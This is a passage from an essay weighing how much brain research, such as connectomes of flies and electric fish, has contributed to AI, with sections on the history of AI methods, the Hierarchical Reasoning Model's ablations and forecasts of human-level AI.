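Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that researchers can't start from the brain alone, because they would not know what to look for. Their example is the barn owl, which finds prey in the dark by sound. In one part of its brain, neurons receive signals from the two ears through axons of steadily varying length. Someone who knows that owls locate sounds can see what the varying lengths are for. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and a longer axon from that ear delays its signal so that it arrives at the same time as the right ear's. A neuron that responds when both signals arrive together therefore indicates a direction. Without knowing that owls hunt by sound, few people would have thought to measure the axons.

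Patel noted that AI researchers have repeatedly invented a method before neuroscientists found something like it in the brain. This fits Buzsáki's worry, since neuroscientists may be finding only what they already have a name for. Marblestone answered that networks built for AI predict activity in the visual cortex better than neuroscientists' own models, and that dopamine neurons appear to follow an equation from reinforcement learning. He would fund both approaches. His examples are good evidence that some AI concepts fit some parts of the brain, but they can't rule out that the brain also works in ways AI has no concepts for.

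### The fly's compass

A fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. Its compass neurons have branches that form a ring in the middle of the brain, and neighbouring neurons stand for neighbouring directions. One patch of the ring is active at any moment, and it moves round as the fly turns.

Active compass neurons excite one another through a loop, which sustains the patch of activity. Inhibitory neurons suppress the rest of the ring, so there is only one patch. When the fly turns, signals about the speed of the turn activate another group of cells on one side. Each of these cells receives input from one part of the ring and excites the part next to it, which moves the patch along the ring. Visual landmarks correct the errors that build up.

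In this case the wiring diagram almost looks like the algorithm. But the detailed connectome of this region appeared in 2021, after researchers had found the moving patch by recording from living flies and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* had explained how turning signals shift it. Theorists had also proposed ring circuits in the 1990s to explain similar neurons in rats.

*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* shows which types of sensory neuron connect directly to the compass. Experimenters had found that one type, which responds to wind direction, does not directly affect the compass. The map explains why, since these neurons make no direct synapses onto the compass cells. The connectome left some questions open, such as which neurons supply the inhibition. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares two families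 of connectome-based models that give different answers.

The fly is also an unusually easy case because its ring is hard to miss, even for someone mapping the brain who has never heard of ring circuits. According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, the corresponding cells in mammals are spread over several brain regions, so the same person might never notice that they form a ring.

### How an electric fish cancels its own signal

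The compass circuit shows that wiring can help to explain a computation. Marblestone hopes for more, namely a learning rule, and the best example so far comes from the elephantnose fish of Africa. It senses the faint electric fields of its prey, and it also emits electric pulses of its own to scan its surroundings and communicate. Each pulse is far stronger than the prey's signal and disturbs the fish's receptors for about a tenth of a second. A region called the electrosensory lobe learns to remove the disturbance:

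1. When the brain commands the electric organ to fire, a copy of the command goes to the lobe. It arrives through many small granule cells, which become active at different moments after the command.
2. Learning cells in the lobe receive these signals together with the reports from the skin.
3. If a granule cell is active just as the learning cell fires, the connection between them weakens. This is the reverse of Hebb's rule.
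4. The connections keep changing until the granule cells' combined input mirrors the effect of the fish's own pulse and cancels it. Researchers call this input a negative image.
5. The prey's signal does not follow the command at a regular delay, so the negative image leaves it out and the fish can detect it.

Biologists knew most of this long before they had a map. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how Curtis Bell gave fish an artificial pulse each time their brains issued the command. Neurons in the lobe reacted strongly at first and much less after many repetitions. Later experiments identified the reversed Hebbian rule. *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* (Muller, Zadina and colleagues, 2019) then showed that the lobe learns in two layers. Cells in the middle layer learn the negative image and pass it on to the output cells, which also do some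 learning.

The middle cells have to learn and send signals at the same time, whereas AI systems usually do the two in separate phases. Muller and colleagues found that these cells produce two kinds of spike. Broad spikes occur about once a second and control learning, while narrow spikes occur about 50 times a second and carry the prediction to other cells. Muller, Abbott and Sawtell (2023) worked out how sensory input can control the two kinds independently. All this happens inside single cells, so a list of the connections between cells would not have revealed it.

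Biologists also knew that some connections in the lobe change quickly and others slowly, but they didn't know why. The map, published in *Nature* in September 2026, helped explain this. Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* reports that the lobe always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fish's pulse adds 10 units to the input and that each cell starts by predicting 0. After four pulses, a fast cell that corrects half its error each time predicts 9.4, while a slow cell that corrects a tenth predicts only 3.4. Once both have learned to predict 10, a chance disturbance raises one reading to 14. The fast cell moves its prediction to 12, so it will subtract 2 units too many from the next signal. The slow cell moves only to 10.4. Fast cells therefore adapt sooner when conditions change, but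 noise causes them larger errors.

In *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction*, Perks, Petkova and colleagues (2026) combined the circuit's wiring with a computer model constrained by earlier recordings. The model showed how the circuit can keep its predictions fast and accurate despite noise and changing surroundings. The researchers call their findings a blueprint for using connectomes to study learning in vertebrates.

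The study supports Marblestone's view, because the map revealed something about how a brain organises its learning. It also shows how much else researchers need to know before a map can reveal this. The map could not show how fast any cell learns, and researchers already knew the circuit's task and its learning rule. In 2019, Muller and colleagues had even suggested that the lobe's two layers might learn at different speeds, with the middle layer making a quick, rough correction and the output cells refining it.

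Theory may let researchers learn more from such maps. The lobe, like the cerebellum, belongs to a family of circuits that spread their inputs across a much larger number of cells before learning from them. *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) derives a mathematical link between the wiring of a simplified circuit of this type and what it learns most easily. The circuit learns a task more easily if the task depends on inputs that the wiring samples more often than others, or on groups of inputs that tend to reach the same cells. With a result like this, a researcher could estimate from a map what the circuit evolved to learn.

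### How few biological details may be needed

Maps and emulations aim to capture as much detail as possible. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that researchers can infer many of the brain's algorithms from only a few biological details. They distinguish details that limit which algorithms are possible from details that help any algorithm run. In a computer, for example, the amount of memory limits what programs can do, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't favour one program over another. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that ion channels, the shapes of dendrites and much of the cell's chemistry usually just help any algorithm run.

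They think it does matter that a neuron's firing rate can't be negative and that firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons must represent two independent quantities, x and y, each between −1 and 1. If each neuron handles one quantity, they can fire at rates of x + 1 and y + 1, which never fall below zero and average 1. The neurons could instead represent the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which contain the same information. But each mixture can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41 and fires 41% more on average. So if the extremes of x and y often occur together, a brain that saves energy will tend to give each neuron one quantity.

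If each neuron represents one meaningful quantity, recordings from single cells can show which quantities the brain uses, and so suggest the steps in its algorithm. Such recordings would be hard to interpret if neurons represented arbitrary mixtures. Whittington and Dorrell point out that artificial networks trained to keep track of their position develop the same kind of circuit as the fly's compass. Some researchers may therefore be able to learn about brains by examining trained networks, which costs far less than experiments on animals.

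Whittington and Dorrell are more hopeful than Lillicrap and Kording that people can understand what a brain has learned. Whittington and Dorrell's best examples, such as navigation, have simple and well-defined solutions, so the two papers may both be right about different abilities. They call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". They say that vision, where researchers often don't know what task a region performs, needs much more work, and that language also lacks a precise description. They also set aside how synapses learn, so their method would be little help to someone who wants the brain's learning rule for AI, because it finds only the algorithms that the rule produces.

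### From fish and flies to human reasoning

For the fly and the fish, researchers could state the task in a sentence, and they had recordings and a theory before they had the map. Nobody can say as clearly what the brain computes when a person plans a journey or spots a flaw in an argument. Neuroscientists have found neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to abstract steps, such as reversing a sequence. That is closer to reasoning than anything in the fly, but reversing a sequence is still far simpler than most problems people solve.

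The fish also has an easier learning problem. Its receptors provide the right answer after every pulse, several times a second, and each learning cell can compare its prediction with that signal. A person trying a method on a mathematical problem may find out hours later that it doesn't work, and then has to work out which step was wrong. Muller and colleagues point out that the fish's middle layer seems to learn without error signals from the output layer. A circuit that doesn't need such signals can't show how the cortex identifies the faulty step in a long chain of thought.

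Marblestone's approach might avoid much of this difficulty if Byrnes is right that the whole cortex runs variations of one learning algorithm. Researchers could then look for that algorithm in mice, without having to decipher human thoughts. They can control what a mouse experiences, record its brain activity as it learns and map the same tissue afterwards. But if human reasoning depends on innate circuits that mice lack, studying mice would give them only part of the answer.

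An emulation of a human brain would allow experiments that are impossible on people. Researchers could copy it, teach each copy something different and compare every synapse afterwards. But the emulation would have to learn as a person does, so its builders would first need to know the brain's learning rules. They could avoid this only by simulating the chemistry of the synapses in enough detail for learning to happen by itself. That would take far more computing power, and measurements that nobody yet knows how to make.

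## What brain research has given AI, and what AI has done without it

Kurzweil's last premise is that engineers can take principles from the brain and build them into machines. AI researchers have borrowed from brains since the 1940s, so we can judge this premise against a long record. Six ideas have mattered a great deal to AI: the artificial neuron, backpropagation, convolutional networks, learning from reward-prediction errors, experience replay and the transformer. Brain research contributed a lot to some of them and almost nothing to others.

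### Neurons, backpropagation and image recognition

AI took the idea of the artificial neuron from brain research. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of their simplified neurons could compute logical functions. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a network that used feedback on its mistakes to learn to recognise patterns.

Backpropagation, which trains networks with many layers, arose separately. It calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the network's error, then adjusts every weight to reduce that error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a first weight of 2 and then by a second weight of 3. An input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 5. Lowering the first weight by 0.01 would lower the output by 0.03, while lowering the second by 0.01 would lower it by 0.02. The algorithm therefore lowers both weights, but lowers the first by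 1.5 times as much as the second.

The method is ordinary calculus and uses no facts about brains. However, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) points out that people who studied the mind were the first to see what the method meant for understanding intelligence. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, where all the paper's contributors worked.

Convolutional networks, which came to dominate computer vision, have the best claim of any AI method to be based on measurements of the brain. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found cells that respond to light in only one part of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their work in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train such a network to read handwritten digits.

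In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the psychologist Samuel Gershman went back to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings to see how much of them the engineers had used. In a convolutional network, all the cells in a group respond to the same pattern, each in a different place. According to Gershman, the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded differed from one another. The areas they responded to had different layouts and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye and nine to either.

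The assumption was wrong about the brain, as the recordings showed, but it made the networks practical. Suppose a network looks for a pattern in every 5-by-5 patch of a 100-by-100-pixel image. There are 9,216 such patches. If each had its own detector with 25 weights, the network would have to learn 230,400 numbers, but if they all share one detector, it has to learn only 25. The engineers took the general layout from the brain and added this simplification themselves.

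### The dopamine story

Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards and punishments. The computing society ACM gave Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton the Turing Award for developing it, and named AlphaGo and ChatGPT among the method's successes (ACM, 2025). Their best-known contribution is temporal-difference (TD) learning, a rule by which a program learns from its errors in predicting reward.

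Psychologists already had a simpler error-correcting rule, the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which only surprising outcomes cause learning. Barto and Sutton met in the late 1970s on a project at the University of Massachusetts to test the ideas of Harry Klopf, who thought that individual neurons seek reward. According to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, they had five years of funding and had to give their sponsors little more than a report, so they followed their interests.

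They wanted a machine to learn from rewards that arrive long after the events that lead to them. TD learning does this by comparing each prediction with the next one, without waiting for the final result:

error = reward received + new prediction − old prediction

The program then moves the old prediction part of the way towards the new information. Suppose a bell sounds, then a light comes on, then food worth 1 arrives. All predictions start at 0, and each moves by half the error.

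| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Bell's prediction afterwards | Error when the food arrives | Light's prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, only the light comes to predict food. On the second, the light already predicts food, so the bell starts to predict it too. After many trials, both predictions are close to 1 and the food causes almost no error. The error now occurs at the bell, which nothing predicted. If the food fails to arrive, the error is about −1 at the moment it was due.

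Neuroscientists were meanwhile struggling to make sense of dopamine neurons, which clearly had something to do with reward but also responded to sights and sounds, and whose responses changed as an animal learned a task. According to *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), a few researchers who knew both fields recognised in the mid-1990s that these responses matched the errors that TD learning calculates. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) sets out the match. An untrained monkey's dopamine neurons fire when it gets unexpected juice. Once the monkey has learned that a signal comes before the juice, they fire at the signal instead. If the juice then doesn't come, their firing drops at the moment it was due.

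Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected an earlier paper on the idea seven times before one published it in 1996. Thousands of experiments have since tested the theory, and Dabney and Kurth-Nelson call it one of the most successful quantitative theories in neuroscience.

The explanation of dopamine therefore went from AI to neuroscience. The origin of the TD learning rule itself is more contentious. Hassabis and colleagues say its development was "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal conditioning. A dog that has learned to link a light with food, for example, can learn to respond to a bell that comes before the light, even if the bell never comes directly before food. TD learning explains this naturally. Gershman agrees that such studies were an inspiration, but only in a weak sense. He points out that papers Barto and Sutton published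 in 1981 and 1990 drew on much the same experiments, but only the second used TD learning. He argues that if the data had been enough to suggest the rule, they would have found it the first time. In his view, the advance came from working out exactly what problem a learner has to solve.

His argument depends on the dates. NSF, the US science funding agency, says that Barto and Sutton had already used TD learning to explain animal behaviour in 1981. Even on that account, they drew on animal behaviour and a speculative theory of neurons rather than the dopamine findings, which came later.

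The same thing happened with a refinement called distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary TD learning predicts the average reward. The newer method uses many predictors, and some react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an ordinary predictor settles at 5. One that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles at 7.5, and one that does the reverse settles at 2.5. Together, the predictors describe the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

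This improved programs that play Atari games, which led researchers at DeepMind to ask whether brains use it too. Nobody had yet designed an experiment to look for it. The researchers worked with a Harvard laboratory that had recorded dopamine cells in mice while the animals received unpredictable amounts of water. Different cells behaved as if they expected different amounts, and the ones that reacted more strongly to good surprises seemed to expect more. The team could reconstruct the range of rewards from the cells' firing.

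### Replay and attention

In experience replay, a program stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them. DeepMind's Atari-playing program used it in 2015, partly because successive frames of a game are so alike that a network trained on them in order learns badly. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory directly inspired the method. According to those theories, the hippocampus records new events quickly and later replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so doesn't overwrite what it has already learned.

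Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran helped build the Atari player, so they know what its designers had in mind. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist, had already used experience replay to train simulated agents by 1992, three years before the main paper on the theory of memory that Hassabis and colleagues cite. DeepMind may have adopted the method because of brain research, but it came from engineering.

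Brain research had less influence on the transformer, even though the transformer's central mechanism is called "attention". When a transformer processes a word, it assigns a weight to every other word available to it and combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Earlier image-recognition programs had a more biological kind of attention, processing one part of a picture at a time and then selecting where to look next, as eyes do. Hassabis and colleagues see the use of attention in machine translation, from which the transformer developed, as part of the same line of influence. But the transformer's designers in 2017 wanted a network that could process all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) say that transformer attention mirrors processes in the cortex, but a resemblance doesn't show that the idea came from brain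 research.

### Two readings of the record

Hassabis and colleagues argue that it makes sense to study the brain because it is the one system known to work, while very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would. They expect brain research to suggest new algorithms, and to show that an algorithm engineers already have is worth pursuing because the brain uses it too. They don't propose copying the brain's circuits, and they contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project. Zador and co-authors went further in a 2023 paper that Gershman quotes, calling neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI.

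Gershman thinks ideas have mostly flowed the other way, into neuroscience. "Principles are not resting on the surface of measurement data," he writes. Neuroscientists took information theory from communications engineering and their models of memory from physics, and needed these theories before they could see the matching patterns in their recordings. He accepts that engineers can't copy every detail of the brain and that inspiration will always be loose, but he thinks researchers can't decide which details to carry over without already having a computational theory.

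Both sides value convergence, where engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, as happened with distributional reinforcement learning. Gershman recommends looking for it, and it is the second benefit on Hassabis's list. They disagree about whether the brain is a good source of new ideas. History can't fully settle that, because nobody knows how long engineers would have taken to invent convolutional networks without Hubel and Wiesel. Even a vague hint can save years if it leads people to try the right family of designs first.

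But Kurzweil's plan needs more than vague hints from brain research. Of the six ideas, only convolutional networks began with recordings from particular brain cells, and the engineers ignored much of what the recordings showed. None of the six required a connectome or a brain simulation.

Some neuroscientists think neuroscience and AI have worked together too little. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, argues for AI that draws much more on neuroscience. It acknowledges that language models match or beat people on many language tasks, but describes them as fragile and inefficient. It also hypothesises that a generally intelligent agent needs a body, real or simulated, because every intelligent creature we know of has one.

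### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Removing the brain-inspired parts of a system to see whether it gets worse can give more direct evidence of their value than history does. Researchers did this with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, HRM, based on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex guide lower ones, the higher areas work more slowly, and signals pass back and forth between areas many times. HRM has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast one, meant for detail. The fast module updates several times while the slow one stays fixed, then the slow one updates once and the cycle repeats. An outer loop feeds the result back into the model up to 16 times to improve its answer.

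With only 27 million parameters, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM also solved difficult Sudokus and mazes on which the language models in the comparison scored zero. The results attracted millions of views online, and many people credited HRM's brain-like architecture.

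ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, then ran its own tests, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which the testers still found impressive for such a small model. But when they replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM uses more computing power than the transformer, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

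The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the model refine its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop helped most during training. Even when limited to a single pass, a model trained with refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it.

HRM's ability to learn from few examples also looked less remarkable. It had trained on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, though not on the answers it had to give. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of its performance came from fitting the particular test puzzles, and it could not attempt a puzzle it had not trained on.

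Four months after HRM, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's repeated refinement but drops the biological justification. The paper reinterprets the slow module's state as the current answer and the fast module's state as scratch work, and TRM uses one small network to update both.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) | Sudoku-Extreme |
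|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, as published | 27 million | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| HRM, on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% | not tested |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 45% | 8% | 87% |

One of Jolicoeur-Martineau's changes is especially awkward for the biological approach. Wang and colleagues had avoided full backpropagation through HRM's repeated steps, partly because the brain is unlikely to use it, and adjusted the weights using only the last steps. TRM solved 56.5% of the Sudokus when trained this way and 87.4% when trained with backpropagation through a full cycle of steps. TRM's paper won first place in that year's ARC Prize paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

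Later work mostly confirms that the two-module design is unnecessary. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that simpler networks that also refined their answers repeatedly did about as well as HRM on Sudoku, while networks that made a single pass did much worse. They also interfered with HRM's two states to see what each one did. In Sudoku the developing solution was mainly in the slow state, but in mazes the fast state held the route while the model was working it out. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed division between planning and detail.

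One of the three features, running parts of the network at different speeds, may have been useful. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged TRM's two states into one but let different parts of it change at different speeds. The fastest parts take on a new value at every step, while the slowest move only a forty-ninth of the way towards it. The model reads its answer from the slower half. This version beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1, whereas an earlier attempt to use a single state without the different speeds had cut TRM's Sudoku score by 15.5 points. Glass and colleagues think the slow parts help because they stop the network from memorising its training puzzles. Engineers had used networks with several speeds long before HRM, so this result doesn't show that the idea had to come from the brain.

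HRM is only one design, and it borrowed loosely from general descriptions of the cortex, so its results are weak evidence about what a carefully measured circuit, such as the electric fish's, could offer. But HRM does show that a brain-inspired system can succeed for reasons other than its brain inspiration.

### Allen's third route

The most capable AI systems of 2026 did not come from a map or simulation of a brain, and they can do things that few people expected so soon. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer checked every step, and the communities that maintain the checking language certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

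Progress on unfamiliar puzzles was just as fast. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must discover the rules of an interactive environment by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

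AI systems can also keep working on a problem for much longer. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

Allen and Greaves expected all three of their routes to be slow, but building AI from scratch has progressed much further than understanding or duplicating the brain. This progress counts against their pessimism about AI research, though not against their pessimism about neuroscience. It also counts against Kurzweil's view that the brain would be a critical source of the algorithms.

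Today's systems still consist of artificial neurons, and their training uses reinforcement learning, which a defender of Kurzweil can cite in his favor. But those ideas date from the 1940s to the 1980s. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction was about what better scanning and simulation would add, and so far they have added little to the leading systems. The achievements also make it harder to maintain that general intelligence requires a body, at least if that means intelligence for intellectual work. Fellous and colleagues define intelligence more broadly, to include surviving in a changing environment, which a mathematical proof doesn't test.

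### Learning from little data

The best remaining argument for studying the brain is that it still does some things far more efficiently than AI. Patel pointed out to Adam Marblestone that companies train language models on vastly more data than a person ever gets. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as many.

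The gap is smaller for a model that has already been trained. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues gave the example of recognising a new handwritten character after seeing it once, which was easy for people but difficult for the AI of the time. ARC-AGI-3 is a much harder test of the same kind of ability, and the best models now do well on it. The remaining gap is mostly in how much training it takes to reach that point. Comparing word counts overstates even that gap, because people inherit the results of evolution and also learn from sight, touch and movement, none of which a word count includes.

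One possible explanation is Marblestone's guess that the brain has better training goals. He also suggests that the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. A language model learns mainly to predict the next word. It can work out what belongs between "the quick brown fox" and "the lazy dog", but it learns this skill indirectly. Such a cortex would be built to fill in missing words or predict a sight from a sound, as well as to fill any other gap, so it could learn more from each experience. Marblestone presents this as one possibility among several, and says nobody knows what the cortex is trained to do.

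The Astera Institute, which also employs Byrnes, is betting on a third explanation. It has started a programme based on the work of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who hopes to build vision systems that need less training. These systems would have some basic facts about the world built in, such as that surfaces bound objects and that a nearer surface hides what is behind it. An ordinary network has to learn these facts from huge numbers of images. The programme had only just begun when Marblestone described it to Patel, so he could report a design but no results. He also mentioned a small success by his friend Joel Dapello, who put a model of the first stage of the visual cortex in front of a convolutional network and improved its performance in some respects.

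Tsao's approach conflicts with the bitter lesson because it builds in human knowledge that a larger network could learn on its own. It could still be useful where data are scarce, as in robotics.

### Learning without forgetting

People keep learning throughout their lives. Fellous and colleagues describe language models, by contrast, as having only two modes: a long, expensive period of training, and use, during which their weights don't change. Training them further on new material tends to degrade what they learned earlier. Brains seem to avoid this partly by consolidating memories during sleep.

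Brain research has already produced one algorithm for this problem, and its history is closer to Kurzweil's plan than that of the six ideas. Neuroscientists used microscopes to watch individual synapses in living animals as they learned. Some synapses grew and then stayed enlarged for months, even as the animals learned other tasks. When experimenters reversed the growth, the animals forgot. In 2017 DeepMind researchers used the same principle in a method called elastic weight consolidation. When a network that knows task A starts to learn task B, the method trains it to minimise

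error on B + k × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (change in the weight)²

Importance measures how much task A depends on a weight, and k sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. If one weight is 100 times as important as another, changing it by the same amount adds a penalty 100 times as large, so the network learns B mainly by changing weights that A hardly uses. The method let a single network learn several Atari games in turn. But Fellous and colleagues still listed the problem as an open question in January 2026, so the method was at best a partial solution.

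The gap also matters less than it used to. A model can write notes, search them later and work with very long documents without changing its weights. METR's 27-hour tasks suggest how far that can go. It is less clear whether notes could replace the years of learning that turn a new employee into an expert, because much of what an expert knows is hard to write down.

### Energy

The brain's advantage over AI is easiest to measure in energy use, where it is still enormous. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drew one kilowatt, including cooling, the run used about 350 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 66,000 brains use in 30 years.

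However, a company can copy a trained model, so the energy used to train it is small when spread over millions of users. The energy used to run the model matters more, and it depends heavily on the chips. Fellous and colleagues blame much of the waste on simulating networks with digital circuits, and propose chips that compute with continuous voltages, as neurons do. Gershman also thinks biology can guide engineers on energy, and says that some experimental chips that communicate with spikes already use dramatically less power. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, he suggested limiting its computers to the power a light bulb uses, but the directors didn't take up the suggestion.

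The brain's low energy use is weak evidence that software is what AI lacks, because better chips would make AI cheaper to run without supplying a missing algorithm. The brain's ability to learn from little data is much better evidence, but it shows only that such learning is possible. Engineers might find their own method, as they did with backpropagation, and neuroscientists might then recognise it in the brain.

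## What the dispute implies for forecasts of human-level AI

Kurzweil's predictions of when and how human-level AI would arrive have held up very differently. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it could not tell it from a person. He expected brain research to make this possible. Robots small enough to travel through capillaries would scan the brain from inside during the 2020s, and scientists would have working software models of human intelligence by the middle of that decade.

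### Dates and routes

Many readers saw an incorrect version of Kurzweil's best-known prediction about the brain. In 2010 PZ Myers attacked him for claiming that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that by reverse-engineering he meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. The correction moved the deadline from about 2020 to about 2030 and made the prediction harder to check, because he did not say how many principles would be enough.

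Henry Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. Allen and Greaves were more skeptical in 2011, doubting that human-level AI would arrive even by 2045.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI, through brain research | 2029 | Date still possible, but the leading systems came by another route |
| Kurzweil: the brain's basic principles of operation | about 2030 | Good accounts of a few circuits in flies and fish, none of human reasoning |
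| Markram: a simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| Allen and Greaves: human-level AI unlikely | by 2045 | Still open, but AI research has moved much faster than they expected |

If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and grows out of language models, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about how it would be developed. Allen and Greaves will have been wrong about the date, though right that neuroscience would progress slowly. This would support Kurzweil's extrapolation of computing power, since cheap computing made language models possible, but it would lend little support to his extrapolation of progress in brain scanning. It would also fit Kokotajlo's argument from the history of flight.

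### How the bottleneck shapes progress

If computing power is the limit, a forecaster needs only two numbers, the amount required and the rate of growth. If human-level AI needs 1,000 times the computing of today's largest training run, and training runs keep growing fivefold a year, it would arrive in about 4.3 years. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten would move the date back by only 1.4 years, so when growth is fast, even large errors about the brain change the forecast fairly little. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same mistake would move the date back by 6.6 years.

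Suppose human-level AI depends on a missing idea rather than on faster hardware, and researchers have a 5% chance of finding that idea each year. They would have a 23% chance of finding it within five years, even odds within about 13 and a half, and a 36% chance of still looking after twenty. Ten years of failure would not change the forecast for the next ten, because nothing measurable happens as the discovery gets closer. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so computers powerful enough to exploit the idea would already exist when somebody found it. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, and it could let AI improve very suddenly.

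The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure. Scott Alexander tries to in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last big advance was T years ago, the chance of waiting at least t more years for the next is T/(T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of another advance of that size within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since 9/(9 + 3) is 75%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

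Alexander concludes that people who think AI needs a new paradigm still can't dismiss the chance of human-level AI in the next few years. That seems right, but the rule estimates when the next comparable advance will come, which might not be the one human-level AI needs. AI researchers made several large advances before language models, and none was enough to produce human-level AI.

He also doubts that a missing idea would break the trend. In his view, past paradigms became useful when older methods stopped improving with scale, and then let scaling continue. Companies have little reason to risk a new method while the old one still works. If the old one stopped working, they would try the proposals they already had, and progress might resume after a few months. On this account, extrapolating from language models gives the best forecast even if language models never reach human level.

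The hardware and software bottlenecks can also interact. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a plausible estimate of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, would have cost about $3 million in 2019 and roughly $200,000 by 2025. Small laboratories can now test learning algorithms at a scale that only large companies could afford before, so the yearly chance of finding a missing algorithm may be rising even if nobody knows what it is.

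### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case that human-level AI will arrive abruptly. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence, which he describes as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that the human cortex has it, and that language models never will. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them can do anything of practical use. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

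He expects the algorithm to need very little computing, and guesses that training it would take less than a thousandth of what companies used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 that year took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so by that estimate the new system would need at most 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips running at full speed could do that in a little over three weeks, so a forecaster watching for large new data centres would have no warning.

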